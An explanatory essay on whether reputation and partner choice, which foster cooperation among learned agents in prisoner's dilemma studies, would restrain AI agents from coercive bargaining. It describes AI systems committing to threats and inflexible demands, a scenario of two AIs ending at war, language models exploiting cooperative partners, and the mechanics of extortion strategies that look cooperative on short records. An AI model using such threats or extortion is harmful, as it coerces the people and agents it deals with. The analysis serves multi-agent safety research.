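# Whether reputation effects in learned-agent prisoner's dilemmas carry over to coercive bargaining

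## Two kinds of game and two effects of reputation

In game theory, a reputation is information about a player's past conduct that later counterparts can see and act on. Researchers often study its effects in the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Some of this work uses learned agents, whose behaviour comes from training. These are either reinforcement learners, which improve by trial and error against a reward signal, or language models. Several studies also replace random matching with partner choice, which lets agents pick, refuse or leave counterparts. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), agents that could choose partners came to cooperate most of the time after about 15,000 training episodes, while agents matched at random quickly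 learned to defect.

In bargaining, by contrast, two parties have something to divide, each prefers a deal to no deal, and more for one means less for the other. An agent can try to gain by publicly committing itself to a demand it cannot lower, or to a harm it will inflict if the other side refuses. Some writers on AI worry that advanced agents will race to do this. Others reply that visible records and a choice of partners would teach agents restraint, as they do in the prisoner's dilemma. This reply holds only if a bad record has the same effect in both kinds of game.

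### Three games

*Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (O'Connor, 2019) gives payoff tables for two of the relevant games and describes a third in words.

In the prisoner's dilemma each player either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting therefore earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone.

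In the Nash demand game, two players each claim 3, 5 or 7 from a resource of 10 at the same time. If the claims total 10 or less, each player gets what it asked for. Otherwise both get nothing. The game has three equilibria: both ask for 5, or one asks for 7 and the other for 3, either way round. No single demand is best against every opponent, since the best reply to 5 is 5 but the best reply to 7 is 3.

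In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum. If the proposer offers 2 out of 10 and the responder accepts, the proposer keeps 8; if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, and a proposer who expects this should offer as little as possible. O'Connor notes that in experiments, however, proposers make fairly high offers and responders reject low ones, with variation between cultures. A responder's acceptance threshold is the smallest share it will accept. A responder with a visible and firm threshold of 4 is also making a demand, since a proposer who knows the threshold does best to offer 4.

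### Coercive commitment and its two forms

Economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) gives the classic account of how a bargainer gains by limiting its own options. In its main example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. Claiming that he won't pay more is not enough, because the seller knows that he would. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. He would walk away instead, so the seller can only take $16,000 or lose the sale.

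This is a coercive commitment, which means binding oneself, visibly and in advance, to an inflexible demand or a threat so that the other side gives way. The seller has to know about the bet, or it only takes away the buyer's flexibility. The buyer also has to commit first. If the seller has already committed to $19,000, both sides are bound to incompatible positions and no sale happens.

The house buyer's commitment is an inflexible demand, a claim to a fixed share that the agent will not lower even if no deal results. A threat is a conditional promise to harm the other side if it does not comply. Schelling illustrates the difference with two simple games between players named North and East. In an ordinary bargaining game, whoever first commits to a choice wins, because the other player then does best by going along with it. In the game that involves a threat, North plans a move that benefits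 North at East's expense, and East can answer with a move that hurts them both. East would gain nothing by committing to the harmful move outright. East has to commit to retaliating if North goes ahead and not otherwise, and has to do so beforehand, because once North has moved, East can only lose by retaliating.

A threat can succeed even when carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target, if the target believes it. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, works through a payoff matrix in which the winning player relies on such a threat.

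Software agents may be able to commit in ways that people can't, such as by letting others read their code. According to earlier work surveyed in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), agents that can simulate one another may reach cooperation where distrust is the only barrier, but simulation can also leave them worse off by making new threats possible.

### The commitment race and the reply from reputation

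*The Commitment Races problem*, an online essay about advanced AI, starts from agents that choose only by expected consequences. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat because resisting would be worse for it, and it makes threats whenever the target looks likely to give in. Whoever commits first gets the better terms, so each agent has reason to commit early, before it has learned much about the others or thought hard about its commitment. Two agents that commit in ignorance of each other can lock in a disaster. In the essay's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullying, but they use different formulas for a fair split to decide what counts as bullying, and when they meet years later they end up at war.

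The reply based on reputation is that agents rarely bargain only once and in private. If an agent meets many counterparts who can see how it has treated others, a history of ultimatums should drive partners away, and a trained agent should learn to avoid losing them. The essay concedes part of this, that reputation usually dominates at ordinary stakes. For example, even a purely calculating child will not hand over lunch money if doing so invites more bullying. But that example concerns the victim's reputation for resisting, and the reply depends on the aggressor's reputation. The essay also gives reason to doubt that reputation would bind advanced AI systems as tightly as it binds people, partly because their threats could be more devastating.

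*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a post by a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that early good conduct is weak evidence if stakes grow over time, because most agents will behave well while little is at stake, whatever they intend to do later. One commenter replied that if good conduct at low stakes proved so little, fewer agents would bother to fake it, and it would regain some value as a signal. Neither argument is supported by data.

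The same post raises a more serious problem for the reply. A visible history gives an agent an incentive to keep its commitments, which is reassuring when the commitment is to cooperate but much less so when it is to take 70% or carry out a threat.

### What a known record does in each game

In a population where everyone else cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector earns 3 in every match if nobody can see its record. If everybody can see its record, counterparts who reply in their own interest defect against it, and it earns 1, less than the 2 that cooperators earn with one another. If they can also avoid it, it may not play at all. O'Connor describes the general mechanism as correlated interaction, in which cooperation wins when players mostly meet others of their own type. Being known as a defector does not make the next counterpart more generous, leaving aside extortion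 strategies in the repeated game, where the other player's best reply gives the extortioner the higher payoff.

In a population where everyone asks for 5 in the Nash demand game, an agent that always asks for 7 earns 0 if nobody can see its record, because the two demands exceed the amount available. If everybody can see its record, each counterpart can ask for 3 and get it, or ask for more and get nothing. Counterparts who follow their narrow interest ask for 3, and the inflexible agent earns 7. A visible record therefore raises its payoff from 0 to 7, whereas it lowered the defector's from 3 to 1.

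The improvement is the concession gain, the better terms an agent obtains because counterparts believe it will not yield. Bargaining theorists model it with commitment types, players who never concede and whom others cannot at first tell apart from ordinary players. The opposing effect is partner loss, the deals an agent misses because counterparts who know its record avoid it. Which effect is larger depends on the counterpart's outside option, which is what it gets by leaving. Suppose a counterpart can find someone else who will split the 10 evenly. It should leave if it would lose less than 2 by searching, and stay and take its 3 if it would lose more than 2.

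When agents can see each other's records but cannot leave, a sizeable tough minority can persist. Suppose matching is random and a fraction *p* of the population always asks for 7, while the rest ask for 5 from one another and 3 from a known tough agent. A tough agent averages 7(1 − *p*), since it gets nothing when matched with another tough agent. A flexible agent averages 5(1 − *p*) + 3*p*, or 5 − 2*p*. The two averages are equal at *p* = 0.4. If the strategy with the higher average spreads, as evolutionary models usually assume, the population settles with 40% of agents tough. Then 16% of matches end in nothing, and both types average 4.2, compared with 5 if all agents were flexible. This is arithmetic on O'Connor's payoffs, not an experimental result, and it assumes that flexible agents never refuse out of principle.

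Schelling argues that an audience can strengthen a hard bargainer. He calls the pledge of one's reputation a potent means of commitment, sometimes the only one, and says it requires publicity. A union that deals with many plants can convincingly stake its reputation on a wage demand, because a concession at one plant would weaken it at all the others. An employer with a single plant and a single union cannot do the same. The argument that reputation encourages restraint relies on the same conditions, many counterparts and a public record. Schelling argues from cases and logic, without measurements, and warns that such positions can end in stalemate. Still, his argument is enough to show that the presence of an audience does not determine whether reputation makes a bargainer more restrained or more demanding.

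### Matches, agreements and shares

An accounting identity keeps the two effects apart:

**total payoff = number of matches × agreement rate × share obtained**

An agent whose reputation drives partners away gets fewer matches. If its reputation wins concessions, its share rises, and so does the agreement rate if counterparts stop testing whether it will carry out its threats.

The numbers in this example are invented. A flexible agent takes 0.5 of the pie in every match and always reaches a deal, so it earns 0.5 per match. An inflexible agent demands 0.7 and reaches a deal in 80% of its matches, so it earns 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 per match. Over 100 matches, the flexible agent earns 50 and the inflexible one 56. The inflexible agent would also earn 50 if it got only 50 / 0.56, or about 89, matches. Partner choice therefore leaves it worse off than the flexible agent only if it loses more than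 about 11% of its matches because others avoid it. If it lost 5%, it would still earn more, even though observers would correctly report that other agents were avoiding it.

The break-even point moves quickly with the agreement rate:

| Agreement rate at a demand of 0.7 | Payoff per match | Matches it can lose before falling behind |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.70 | 28.6% |
| 90% | 0.63 | 20.6% |
| 80% | 0.56 | 10.7% |
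| 75% | 0.525 | 4.8% |
| 70% | 0.49 | none; it is already behind |

A reputation for never yielding can move an agent up this table. If its record persuades counterparts to stop holding out and its agreement rate rises from 80% to 90%, it has to lose about a fifth of its matches to avoidance before demanding 0.7 earns less than asking for half. Counterparts can also move it down the table without avoiding it. If they accept a demand of 0.7 slightly less than five times in seven, the agent earns slightly less than 0.5 on average and would have done better to ask for half. They give up their own 0.3 each time they refuse, as people do when they reject low offers in the ultimatum game.

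The example assumes that an agent that loses a match earns nothing in its place. An agent loses much less if it can replace each departing partner with a newcomer who has not seen its record, so population size and how widely the record is seen both matter. A study that reports only an agent's share per deal, or only how often others picked it, does not show the agent's total payoff.

### Voluntary exchange and imposed harm

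The first term of the identity assumes that counterparts can influence whether a match takes place. In voluntary exchange they can, since the seller of the house can wait for another buyer. Even some designs with partner selection limit this power. In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023), each agent uses the others' reputations to select a partner for the next ten rounds, and the selected agent cannot refuse. A disreputable agent is therefore selected less often but can still force a match with the partner it selects.

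A threatener who can harm agents from a distance is in a stronger position still. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it demands 3 and will otherwise inflict a loss of 6 at a cost of 1 to itself. Declining to deal with it counts as refusing, and the harm follows. A target does better to pay if it thinks the chance of harm is above one half, and its best evidence for that is a record of threats carried out. If a fraction *c* of targets pay, the threatener earns 3*c* − (1 − *c*) per threat, which is positive once more than a quarter of them pay. A record of carrying out threats raises *c*, so the threatener has to carry out fewer of them. Targets cannot reduce its matches by avoiding it, because they never controlled them.

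This matters for learned agents whose designers teach them to weigh credibility. One prompt in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) instructs a language model acting for the target of a threat always to give in to highly effective threats and never to give in to empty or trivial ones. A threatener facing a target that follows this instruction gains directly from a reputation for follow-through. The instruction is part of an experimental set-up, so it doesn't show how models respond to threats by default.

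Schelling writes that protection against extortion depends on refusal, unavailability or inability to negotiate. A racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer he never finds at home, and a kidnapper cannot collect a ransom if he cannot reach the family. These defences remove the threatener's reason to commit, so they have to be in place before the threat is made. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* adds that verifying another agent's commitment often takes effort from both sides, and a target has little reason to help verify a threat against itself. That would make threats harder to establish than promises, though the post makes an exception for simple automatic mechanisms, which suit destructive threats.

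Third parties can also avoid a threatener. If it needs willing partners for other business, those partners can see its record and stay away, and it then has to weigh what it extorts against what it loses in trade. How much this restrains it depends on how much of its income comes from voluntary exchange.

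## Reputation and partner choice among learned agents in the prisoner's dilemma

The argument that reputation would restrain coercive agents relies on simulations in which selfish agents learned to cooperate. The most direct of these is in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, which compared agents that chose their partners with agents that met at random. Other agents avoided those with a record of defecting, and defected against them when they did meet. Counterparts may also avoid an agent that makes harsh demands in a negotiation, but a selfish counterpart that cannot avoid it does best to give way. Whether the result carries over to bargaining therefore depends partly on how much of the cooperation came from avoidance and how much from retaliation.

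### How the partner-selection experiment worked

Each round began with a selection phase, in which every agent saw whether each other agent had last cooperated or defected and picked one to play with. Any number of agents could pick the same partner, and an agent could not refuse one that picked it. In the play phase, each pair played the prisoner's dilemma once. Two cooperators got 3 points each and two defectors got 1 each. When only one defected, it got 4 and the other got 0. Agents received points only for playing, so they could learn to choose partners only from the results of the matches that followed.

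The agents used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which an agent estimates the long-run reward from each available action in each situation. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, sometimes tries a random one, and adjusts its estimates after seeing what it earned. Each agent had two separate small neural networks, one for choosing partners and one for choosing whether to cooperate. Neither had a built-in preference for fairness or for the group's total score.

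When playing, an agent saw only its partner's last action, which the partner had often taken against someone else. That left four possible strategies: always cooperate, always defect, copy the partner's last action (tit-for-tat), or do the opposite. Agents could not use extortion strategies, which need finer control over when to cooperate.

The researchers ran the simulation 14 times and compared it with random pairing, under which agents never found a cooperative strategy.

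### From defection to tit-for-tat

With partner selection, the populations went through four phases. Agents first learned to defect, because they could not yet tell good partners from bad ones and gained nothing from a good record.

From about 2,500 episodes, agents became better at finding cooperators and exploiting them. They picked partners that had cooperated last time, then defected against them. Cooperators did poorly in these matches but got many more matches than defectors. With enough random exploration, some of the matches turned into mutual cooperation, which gave both agents high rewards.

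At about 5,000 episodes, exploitation fell steeply because agents had begun to defect against partners whose last action was a defection. Mutual cooperation began to rise steadily at about 7,500 episodes and overtook exploitation as the most common outcome at about 10,000. By then, 90% of the agents that others selected had cooperated in their last match.

The final phase began at about 15,000 episodes. Most agents now played tit-for-tat, and a large majority of matches ended in mutual cooperation.

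Agents learned to pick the partners that earned them the most points, and for a while those were the easiest to exploit. Negotiating agents that could see one another's records would have the same reason to seek out counterparts that tend to give way. Public records could therefore help hard bargainers find soft targets, even as they help other agents avoid hard bargainers.

Retaliation also hurt an agent's reputation. The record held only each agent's last action, so a tit-for-tat agent that defected against a defector looked like a defector itself in the next round, and other agents were less likely to pick it. Agents that always cooperated never had this problem. They earned the most in the third phase, while tit-for-tat agents kept defectors in check. The researchers concluded that cooperation would not have emerged without the tit-for-tat agents.

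The result also depended on how much the agents explored. More random exploration took the population through the phases faster but left it with less cooperation at the end. With too little exploration, the population did not reach cooperation even after twice as many episodes.

### Avoidance, retaliation and the price of refusing

The payoffs give a rough estimate of how much a defector loses from avoidance and how much from retaliation, though the researchers did not measure either loss. If everyone else has a good record and each agent picks one partner per round, a cooperator plays about two matches per round, one with the agent it picked and on average one with an agent that picked it, and earns about 6 points.

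| How others treat a lone defector | Matches per round | Points per round |
|---|---|---|
| They cannot see its record | about 2 | about 8 |
| They avoid it, but cooperate if it picks them | 1 | 4 |
| They do not avoid it, but defect against it | about 2 | about 2 |
| They avoid it and defect against it | 1 | 1 |

Retaliation or avoidance alone is enough to bring the defector below the cooperator's 6 points. In the Nash demand game, counterparts who follow their narrow interest give way to an agent known to demand 7 out of 10 instead of retaliating, so only avoidance can penalize that agent.

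In this design, partner choice could make hard bargaining less profitable than even splitting. If other agents never picked the hard bargainer, it would have one match per round and earn 7, against about 10 for an even splitter with two matches. It would fall behind once others withheld more than about 57% of the selections it would otherwise receive, or 28.6% of all its matches.

But the design makes it unusually easy to avoid hard bargainers. Agents see every record, searching for a partner carries no penalty, and one partner can serve any number of agents in the same round, so no agent has to settle for a hard bargainer because the fair ones are busy.

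Whether agents would learn to avoid hard bargainers is a separate question, because cooperation in this experiment came about through retaliation, which self-interest was enough to teach. An agent that defected against a defector got 1 point instead of the 0 it would have got by cooperating, leaving aside the damage to its own record. An agent that refuses a demand of 7, however, gives up 3 points. A selfish learner has no immediate reason to refuse, and without refusals the hard bargainer never has a bad match to learn from.

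The design also bears on coercion because a selected agent could not refuse to play. Avoidance therefore only halved a defector's matches. If agents could refuse, avoidance would hurt a defector more.

The other feature is that being selected by another agent never left an agent worse off, because the lowest payoff was 0, the same as for not playing. This made being selected often worth competing for. The same would not hold if some of the selecting agents were threateners, since a match with one can leave the target worse off than no match.

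### Reputation without partner choice

In a follow-up study, *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021), the same three researchers and a fourth tested the effect of reputation when agents cannot choose whom they meet. Ten Q-learning agents met at random, 200 times per episode. An agent that cooperated lost 1 point and gave its partner a larger benefit, which the researchers varied. Each agent carried a label, 0 or 1, that its next partner could see.

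A social norm, a rule for judging conduct, determined the labels. The study mainly used "stern judging", which labels an agent good for cooperating with good partners and for defecting against bad ones. This removes the penalty that tit-for-tat agents suffered in the earlier experiment, because a justified defection no longer counts against an agent.

Evolutionary models, in which agents copy whoever is doing well, predict about 70% cooperation in a group of ten under this norm when the benefit is five times the cost. The Q-learners cooperated far less at this ratio, and the norm made almost no difference compared with a rule that did not depend on conduct. Even when the benefit was ten times the cost, cooperation reached only about 40%.

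Anastassacos and colleagues argue that the failure occurred because universal defection is still an equilibrium. If everyone else ignores the labels, an agent that cooperates with "good" partners loses 1 point each time and gets nothing back. Reputation turns the prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is best if others cooperate and a mistake if they don't. The learners started among partners who behaved erratically, and settled on defection.

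The labels also have no built-in meaning, so a population that cooperates only with agents labelled 0 can do as well as one that cooperates only with agents labelled 1, provided everyone interprets the labels the same way.

The researchers found two partial remedies:

- **Fixed reciprocators.** They added agents that always cooperated with good partners and defected against bad ones. Once these made up about 20% of the population, the rest reliably learned the same rule.
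- **Introspective rewards.** They mixed each agent's points with what its strategy would earn against a copy of itself. This raised cooperation to at most about 75%, because some agents settled on the opposite reading of the labels.

Used together, the remedies needed only 5% fixed agents to reach at least 90% cooperation.

These results all assumed a central judge. When a randomly chosen third agent judged each encounter instead, without any reward for judging well, cooperation became much harder to achieve. Making half the population fixed reciprocators produced only 30% cooperation among the learners. Adding introspective rewards raised this to 80%.

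This problem would be harder in a negotiation. Here the agents only had to agree on which of two labels was good and which of two actions deserved it. Bargainers would have to agree on how large a demand is too large and whether rejecting a poor offer is bad behavior. Judges with different formulas for a fair split, like the two AI systems in *The Commitment Races problem*, would give the same agent different reputations.

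### Paying to punish

The 2023 simulation in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* added a way to harm other agents. Each population had five agents, and after every game an agent could give up some of its own points to reduce another's. In some versions it could punish its own partner, in others an agent from a match it had not played in, and in others both. The researchers ran each version with and without partner selection, twenty times each.

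Reputation was a running score that rose by 1 for cooperating and fell by 1 for defecting. Punishing a defector raised it by 2, and punishing a cooperator lowered it by 3. With each punishment, the punisher lost 10 points and the target lost 3. If the target had defected, the punisher got back 7 points under one scheme, a net loss of 3, and 12 under the other, a net gain of 2.

When agents lost points for punishing defectors, no population learned to do it, and all of them ended in defection. This happened even with partner selection, where agents chose partners by reputation and a just punisher gained reputation. When agents gained points for punishing defectors, every version ended in cooperation. Partner selection then modestly raised cooperation and total reward where agents punished their own partners, but slightly slowed learning where outsiders did the punishing.

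This seems to conflict with the partner-selection experiment, in which agents learned to cooperate without any separate means of punishment. But the two simulations differ. In the later one, partnerships lasted ten rounds, the record was a cumulative score, and training was much shorter at 2,000 episodes, although the researchers judged this long enough for behaviour to settle. They also never tested partner selection without punishment. The one version without punishment also lacked partner selection, and it ended in universal defection, which fits the 2021 result.

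Punishment is the closest thing in these experiments to carrying out a threat, because it harms the target but also lowers the punisher's own payoff. A threatener that cares about its reputation has to be willing to take such losses now for concessions later. These agents did not learn to take them, which is some reason to doubt that a simple learner would build a reputation for following through on threats.

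The evidence is weak, though, because the design gave agents little to gain from a reputation for punishing. An agent could not announce a punishment beforehand, so the target had no demand to meet. The score also added punishment and cooperation, so a counterpart who saw a high score couldn't tell whether the agent punished reliably or cooperated steadily, and had no particular reason to give way.

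### Reputation built into the reward

In more recent work, reputation changes what agents learn from. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation*, placed 10,000 Q-learning agents on a grid, each playing the prisoner's dilemma only with its four neighbours. Two cooperators got 1 point each and two defectors got nothing. A lone defector got 1 + *b* and its cooperating neighbour lost *b*, so *b* measures the temptation to defect. An agent's reputation ran from 0 to 1, rising when it cooperated and falling when it defected.

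The agents learned from this reward:

**reward = (1 − *r*) × own payoff + *r* × neighbours' average payoff**

Here *r* is the average reputation of the agent's four neighbours. The agent gives weight to its own points when its neighbours have poor reputations, and to their points when they have excellent ones.

The populations reached full cooperation when *b* was 0.42 or less, and switched abruptly to full defection somewhat above that. Near the switch, the outcome depended on chance. At *b* = 0.47, some runs ended in full defection and others at about 80% cooperation, depending on whether early clusters of cooperators survived long enough to grow. Cooperation also required slow learning and a strong weight on future rewards.

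Zhao and colleagues derive an approximate condition for when cooperating is worthwhile. Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by about *b* and raises its neighbours' average payoff by about (1 + *b*)/4. Weighting the loss by 1 − *r* and the gain by *r*, where *r* is the neighbours' reputation, gives a net gain when *r* is above 4*b*/(1 + 5*b*). At *b* = 0.42 the threshold is about 0.54, so the neighbours need reputations slightly above the middle of the scale.

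They stress that reputation leaves the game's payoffs unchanged and provides no direct incentive to cooperate. But it does change the reward the agents learn from. An agent with reputable neighbours learns to value their payoffs because its designers wrote that into the reward formula. The model therefore doesn't show that selfish agents become more restrained when a bad record could hurt them.

The formula would not produce fair bargaining either. Suppose two agents divide a sum of 1, the first takes *x*, and the second has reputation *r*. The first agent's reward is then (1 − *r*)*x* + *r*(1 − *x*). If *r* is below one half, the first agent does best by taking everything it can get, and if *r* is above one half, it does best by giving everything away. Cooperation can win in the prisoner's dilemma because it increases the total payoff, which benefits an agent that puts some weight on others'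 payoffs, but dividing a fixed sum leaves the total unchanged.

### Language models with a public record

Language models have already been trained on a wide range of human and machine text before they play these games. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them, released in 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each model was instructed to maximise its own points.

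The models played four games in which individual gain conflicts with the group's:

- **The prisoner's dilemma.** Two cooperators got 2 points each, two defectors got 1, and a lone defector got 3 while its partner got 0.
- **A trust game.** One player decided whether to invest more with another, who decided whether to share the returns.
- **A public goods game.** Three players could pay into a pot that grew by half before they shared it equally.
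- **The traveller's dilemma.** Two players each named a price from 2 to 5, and the one with the lower price gained at the other's expense.

In the baseline condition, models played once. In the repetition condition, they played the same partner over many rounds. In the reputation condition, they met a new, randomly drawn partner each round and saw what had happened in that partner's last three rounds. A fuller version of the record also covered past rounds played by the partner's earlier partners. The models could not choose or refuse partners.

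The table shows the average payoff in each condition on a scale from 0 (universal defection) to 1 (universal cooperation). The bottom row gives the averages Tewolde and colleagues report, and the other rows give their average payoffs for each game, rescaled in the same way.

| Game | Played once | Repetition | Reputation: partner's record | Reputation: fuller record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
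| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Public goods game | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| All four | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.23 |

Reputation helped about half as much as repetition, and the fuller record did worse than the simple one. In theory, every condition except the baseline can sustain full cooperation among rational players, but universal defection is also an equilibrium.

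Of the four games, only the traveller's dilemma has players choose from a range of numbers, as bargainers do when they make demands. It is also the only game in which reputation made no improvement. That may be a coincidence, because the game is difficult for other reasons and several models undercut their partners from the first round even when the game was repeated.

The models responded much more to bad records than to good ones. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the last round. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. In the partner-selection experiment, by contrast, a cooperative last action made an agent attractive as a partner.

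Only first-round partners lack a history, so one possible explanation is that the models became less cooperative as play went on, whatever the record showed. Another is that they exploited partners with cooperative records, as the Q-learners did in their exploiting phase. The comparison does not distinguish between the two.

The models' written justifications give some support to the idea that they did not see reputation as something to reciprocate. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify these justifications. Reciprocity appeared occasionally under repetition and never under reputation, while uncertainty about the other players appeared in 58% of the reputation cases.

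In the prisoner's dilemma, reputation worked better when future rounds were less likely and when the visible history was shorter. The first result is the opposite of what theory predicts for agents that deliberately invest in a good reputation, since reputation should matter more when future rounds are more likely.

A good record did seem to help somewhat. GPT-4o was the only model that often cooperated in one-shot games, and it earned the least in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, at 0.72 points. With the simple record it earned the most, at 1.58. The researchers ran each combination only three times, and GPT-4o's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5, which earned 1.54, is well within the margin of error.

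*CoopEval* therefore tests whether models use a record when they play, not whether they use it to choose partners. The paper mentions theoretical work on games in which a player can leave a partner and look for another, but the benchmark does not include such games. It is closer to the 2021 experiment with random matching than to the one with partner selection, and its results also suggest that a public record alone gives limited protection against defection.

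### What the records contain and what they leave out

These experiments gave counterparts quite different amounts of information, but all of it concerned cooperation and defection, or punishment for them.

| Work | What the record held | How agents met |
|---|---|---|
| *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* | The last action, cooperate or defect | Each agent picked a partner, or random pairing |
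| Anastassacos and colleagues | A label of 0 or 1 | Random pairing |
| *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* | A running score for cooperating, defecting and punishing | Each agent picked a partner, or random pairing |
| Zhao and colleagues | A value from 0 to 1 that rose with cooperation and fell with defection | Four fixed neighbours |
| Tewolde and colleagues | Results of the last three rounds, with or without earlier partners' results | Random pairing each round |

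None of the records includes demands, acceptance thresholds or threats. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't need them, because the only way to treat a partner badly is to defect. In a negotiation, the nearest equivalent would be a record of whether each meeting ended in a deal, which could be badly misleading. An agent that always demanded 7 out of 10 and got it would have a perfect record. A responder that rejected an offer of 2 would have a failure on its record, much as a tit-for-tat agent looked like a defector after punishing a defector.

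Recording the final split would help, but it would not show whether a demand was inflexible. An agent that left with 7 may have refused to take less, or it may have met a generous partner and been willing to accept 5. An observer can tell only by seeing how it responds to an offer of 5. Estimating a responder's acceptance threshold similarly requires seeing both accepted and rejected offers, because accepting 4 shows that the threshold is 4 or lower, while rejecting 3 shows that it is above 3.

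Threats are the hardest to record, because a successful threat never has to be carried out. The punishment score in the 2023 simulation counts only the punishments that agents inflict. If its agents could also make threats, an agent that threatened ten partners who all gave in would score no lower than if it had never threatened anyone.

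## Extortion learned in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

When the same two players play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, one can coerce the other with an extortion strategy. The victim's best reply to this strategy is to cooperate, but cooperating benefits the extortioner more than the victim. The strategy combines an inflexible demand for the larger share with a threat to defect if the victim resists. Learning agents have found such strategies by themselves, in the same game that most of the reputation studies use.

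### How the strategy works

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can choose a strategy that fixes a linear relation between the two players' long-run average payoffs, whatever the other player does. They called these zero-determinant strategies because each one makes a determinant in their proof equal to zero. In their standard example, two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets 0.

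A player's surplus is the amount by which its average payoff exceeds the 1 point of mutual defection. An extortioner with an extortion factor of 3 enforces this relation:

**extortioner's average payoff − 1 = 3 × (victim's average payoff − 1)**

The extortioner needs to remember only the previous round, and it cooperates with a fixed probability after each of the four possible outcomes. Subtracting three times the victim's surplus in that round from the extortioner's and dividing by 26 gives the probability if the extortioner defected. If it cooperated, the probability is 1 plus that result.

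| Previous round | Payoffs (extortioner, victim) | Extortioner's surplus − 3 × victim's | Probability of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3, 3 | 2 − 6 = −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0, 5 | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only the victim cooperated | 5, 0 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1, 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

This works because the extortioner's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever. Over a long match, its shifts towards and away from cooperation have to cancel out, so the third column has to average zero, which means the extortioner's average surplus is three times the victim's. The argument holds however the victim plays, and Press and Dyson prove that a longer memory wouldn't help the victim either.

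Suppose the victim always cooperates, and let *c* be the long-run share of rounds in which the extortioner cooperates. The extortioner cooperates with probability 11/13 after cooperating and 7/26 after defecting, so *c* = (11/13)*c* + (7/26)(1 − *c*), which gives *c* = 7/11. The extortioner gets 3 points when it cooperates and 5 when it defects, an average of 41/11, or about 3.73. The victim gets 3 points when the extortioner cooperates and 0 when it defects, an average of 21/11, or about 1.91. Their surpluses over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 are 30/11 and 10/11, so the ratio is 3, as required.

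The same calculation for other victims gives these results:

| Victim's rule | Extortioner's payoff | Victim's payoff | Rounds in which the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3.73 | 1.91 | 64% |
| Cooperate at random half the time | 2.56 | 1.52 | 29% |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 | 0% |

### Giving in and refusing

The victim earns more the more it cooperates, so a victim that only tries to raise its own payoff also raises the extortioner's. Press and Dyson simulated a victim that improved its strategy in small steps against a strategy with an extortion factor of 5. In every run the victim reached full cooperation, where it earned 1.59 and the extortioner 3.94. They did not prove that the victim always reaches full cooperation.

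Press and Dyson argue that the repeated prisoner's dilemma becomes an ultimatum game for a victim that understands that the extortioner might change its strategy. The victim can accept a small surplus, or it can defect, which hurts both players, and hope that the extortioner lowers its demand. Defecting for this purpose is pointless if the extortioner has fixed its strategy and stopped paying attention. The extortioner therefore gains from being unable to change its strategy in response, which is Schelling's point about commitment.

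Some players resist extortion without any such reasoning. Tit-for-tat makes the two players' payoffs equal, and the only equal payoffs that also satisfy the extortioner's relation are 1 each. Most agents in the partner-selection experiment ended up playing tit-for-tat, so they would have resisted an extortioner if their matches had lasted long enough for extortion to be possible. People resist too. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) reports an experiment in which people cooperated with extortionate programs half as often as with generous ones.

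### What a last-action record shows

The partner-selection experiment showed agents each potential partner's last action. Against a victim that always cooperates, an extortioner with an extortion factor of 3 cooperates in about 64% of rounds, so an observer who saw only its last action would take it for a cooperator about 64% of the time. An agent that always defects would never be mistaken for a cooperator. The extortioner's rate is 75% at a factor of 2 and 53% at a factor of 5, and it stays above one third however large the factor.

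Longer records help less than one might expect. Tewolde and colleagues showed language models the results of a partner's last three rounds. In such a record, the extortioner with a factor of 3 would show mutual cooperation in all three rounds about 46% of the time (7/11 × 11/13 × 11/13).

The extortioner's record also depends on its victims. If they give in completely, its last action is cooperation 64% of the time. If they cooperate half the time, this drops to 29%. If they refuse, both players soon defect in every round and have equally bad records. A last-action record therefore makes an extortioner look best when its coercion is working.

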